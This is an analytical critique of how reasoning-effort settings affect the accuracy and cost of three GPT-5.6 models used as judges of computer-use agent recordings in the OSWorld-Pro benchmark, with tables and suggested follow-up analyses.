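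### Why did feasibility fall?

Sol's feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9. Sol called subgoals infeasible 9.7 percent of the time with no reasoning and 5.1 percent of the time at max effort, while annotators did so 15.3 percent of the time. The team concludes that more reasoning makes models overestimate feasibility.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether Sol got worse at recognizing infeasible subgoals or only more reluctant to report them. If the three percentages also hold for the steps that count toward the feasibility score, each macro-F1 score implies a particular mix of right and wrong verdicts:

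| Implied result for Sol | None | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible cases caught | 35% | 21% |
| "Infeasible" verdicts that were right | 56% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On these estimates, Sol was about as good at telling feasible from infeasible subgoals at both settings. But its threshold for calling a subgoal infeasible rose, which lowered macro-F1 sharply because infeasible cases are rare. A chart of accuracy would show a flat line, barely above the 84.7 percent a judge would get by calling every subgoal feasible.

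The team suspects that feasibility is partly subjective. For instance, a menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. But human reviewers who had read the guidelines scored 91.6 on this label, so they applied it consistently. The guidelines include rules that the judges' prompt lacks, such as that creating a substitute for a missing file doesn't usually make the original subgoal feasible.

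Adding the definitions to the prompt and rerunning Sol at none and max would show how much of the shortfall comes from missing instructions. Asking for a probability instead of "yes" or "no" would test the shift in threshold directly.

### Luna improves and gets worse

The results for the two cheaper models depend heavily on which column the reader chooses:

| Effort | Terra, step score | Terra, task score | Terra, cost | Luna, step score | Luna, subgoal score | Luna, task score | Luna, cost |
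|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 91.3 | $95.36 | 71.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | $9.53 |
| Low | 75.6 | 89.8 | $97.74 | 70.6 | 88.5 | 89.0 | $9.66 |
| Medium | 76.2 | 90.7 | $98.89 | 71.3 | 85.1 | 87.5 | $9.90 |
| High | 77.1 | 91.3 | $103.44 | 72.9 | 84.0 | 84.9 | $11.28 |
| Xhigh | 79.3 | 90.9 | $114.51 | 74.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 | $13.11 |
| Max | 80.9 | 92.4 | $155.04 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 | $15.45 |

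Luna's step score rose by 2.3 points from low to high effort, while its task score fell by 4.1. The step score rose because Luna got better at judging targets, feasibility and progress. The subgoal and task scores depend only on judging completion, which Luna didn't get better at. High effort would therefore be better for finding the step at which an agent went wrong, but low effort would give better results, at a lower price, for measuring how much of each task the agent finished.

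Luna's step-level completion score fell by only 0.5 points, from 87.0 to 86.5, although its subgoal score fell by 4.5. The two can change by different amounts because the team scored a step's later labels only if the earlier ones were right, but did not filter the subgoal score this way. Feasibility counts only on steps where the judge named the right target, progress only where feasibility was also right, and completion only where progress was right too.

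The set of steps behind each score therefore changes with effort. Suppose a judge at low effort gets progress right on 60 of 100 steps, and gives the right completion verdict on 54 of those 60. At high effort it gets progress right on 20 more steps, which are harder, and gives the right completion verdict on 14 of them. Its completion accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, even if it repeats all its earlier verdicts. To remove this effect, the team could score every label on every step, or only on the steps that pass the filter at all six settings. Either would need only the stored verdicts.

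### Where Terra's curve starts

Terra's step score fell from 77.2 with no reasoning to 75.6 at low effort, so its gain at max effort is 5.3 points measured from low but only 3.7 measured from none. Someone who compared only none with high would see no benefit (77.2 and 77.1), even though high used more than twice as many output tokens.

The progress label accounts for most of this dip, and it shows the same pattern in all three models:

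| Progress score | None | Low | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 69.5 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| Terra | 67.6 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 69.2 |
| Luna | 53.6 | 46.4 | 49.8 | 52.8 |

Sol's step score doesn't show the dip because its completion score jumped at the same time. Terra's progress score didn't return to its starting level until max effort, and Luna's never did.

The paper suggests that too few thinking tokens may cut a model's explicit reasoning short, while a model that doesn't reason in writing can still rely on its internal processing. But an effort setting doesn't interrupt a model the way a thinking cap does, so this explanation requires the models to end their reasoning too early without being cut off. That is plausible, since 640 thinking tokens over 55 steps is about 12 per step.

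Other experiments with OpenAI models have found similar dips. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with reference grades (Cohen's kappa) was 0.750 with no reasoning, 0.700 at low effort and 0.743 at medium. GPT-5.4 Mini also dipped at low effort, but the full-size GPT-5.4 improved from 0.701 to 0.760.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems of increasing size. On the main set, the model scored 20.6 points higher with low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. On the largest problems, it scored 64.5 percent with low effort, compared with 67.0 percent without reasoning and 85.0 percent with medium effort. This fits the idea that a little reasoning is not enough for a large problem, although the gap between 64.5 and 67.0 percent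 is only five answers out of 200.

If too little thinking causes the dip in *OSWorld-Pro*, the dip should be larger for longer recordings. The recordings range from 5 to 149 steps, so the team could check this by splitting its existing results by length. It could also report the share of "yes" answers each judge gave on progress at each effort setting. A change in that share would suggest that low effort shifted the judge's standard for progress, as max effort seems to have done for feasibility.

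### Comparing judges at equal cost

The three models' price ranges don't overlap. Luna's most expensive setting costs $15.45 and Terra's cheapest costs $95.36, while Terra's most expensive costs $155.04 and Sol's cheapest costs $188.99. The table can show where a cheaper judge matches a more expensive one, but not which judge is best at a given price.

The paper gives two such cases. Terra at max effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium effort on the step score (80.9 and 80.1) and cost 22 percent less, and their task scores were almost equal. Luna at max effort roughly matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price. The second comparison favors Luna, because low effort is Terra's worst setting. With no reasoning, Terra cost slightly less than at low effort and beat Luna at max effort on all three levels.

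Luna's low price is also recent. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent on July 30. At the earlier prices, Luna at max would have cost $77 and Terra at low effort $122, so choosing Luna would have saved 37 percent instead of 84. Terra's advantage over Sol would have been 24 percent instead of 22.

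When Sol and Terra use the same number of output tokens, their ranking depends on the budget. Terra's step score was 2.4 points higher than Sol's at about 2,000 tokens per task, but 2.7 points lower at about 7,000.

For the price of running Terra once without reasoning, an operator could run Luna six times at max effort and take a majority vote on each label. The team didn't test repeated judgments, so it isn't clear which would be more accurate.

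### Single runs from one provider

The team ran each judge once at each setting. In early experiments with Luna at medium effort, the step score varied by at most 0.6 points over three runs. If that spread is typical, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of roughly 1 point from the judge's randomness alone. Terra's 1.6-point dip at low effort exceeds this margin, but Luna's 0.4-point dip and Sol's half-point change between high and xhigh don't.

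The early runs don't show how much the individual labels or the task scores vary, or how much the results depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Luna's loss of 4.5 points on the subgoal score is probably real, since it amounts to about 127 of 2,814 subgoals. If 15 percent of these verdicts flipped between low and high effort, and changes within a task had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The team could calculate the standard error without guessing these two values by resampling whole tasks from its stored results.

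The team put a whole recording in each request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about request size, number of images or input length, so all three judges come from one provider. The dip at low effort and the tendency not to call subgoals infeasible could therefore be specific to the GPT-5.6 family.

OpenAI's models may not be typical judges of agents. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared several models' judgments of 128 recordings of phone-using agents. GPT-5.4's agreement with each of the other judges was between 0.53 and 0.74, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 among the others.

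Smaller requests would allow a comparison across providers. *OSWorld-Pro* describes an earlier version of its judge that read one step per request, along with a list of the subgoals targeted so far. It needed about 55 sequential requests for an average recording, and the team abandoned it partly because it was slow. *OpenComputer* (2026) uses a judge that first picks out the steps most likely to contain evidence and then examines those. That judge agreed with people on only 95 of 120 tasks, compared with 113 for a program that inspected the computer's state directly. Either design would change the judge's task, so the experiment would have to be repeated with the GPT-5.6 models under the same conditions as the others.

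Sol's result without reasoning was weak, and that run should be repeated before anyone relies on the 7.2-point gain. The new run would have to use GPT-5.6, because OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol don't support the "none" setting.
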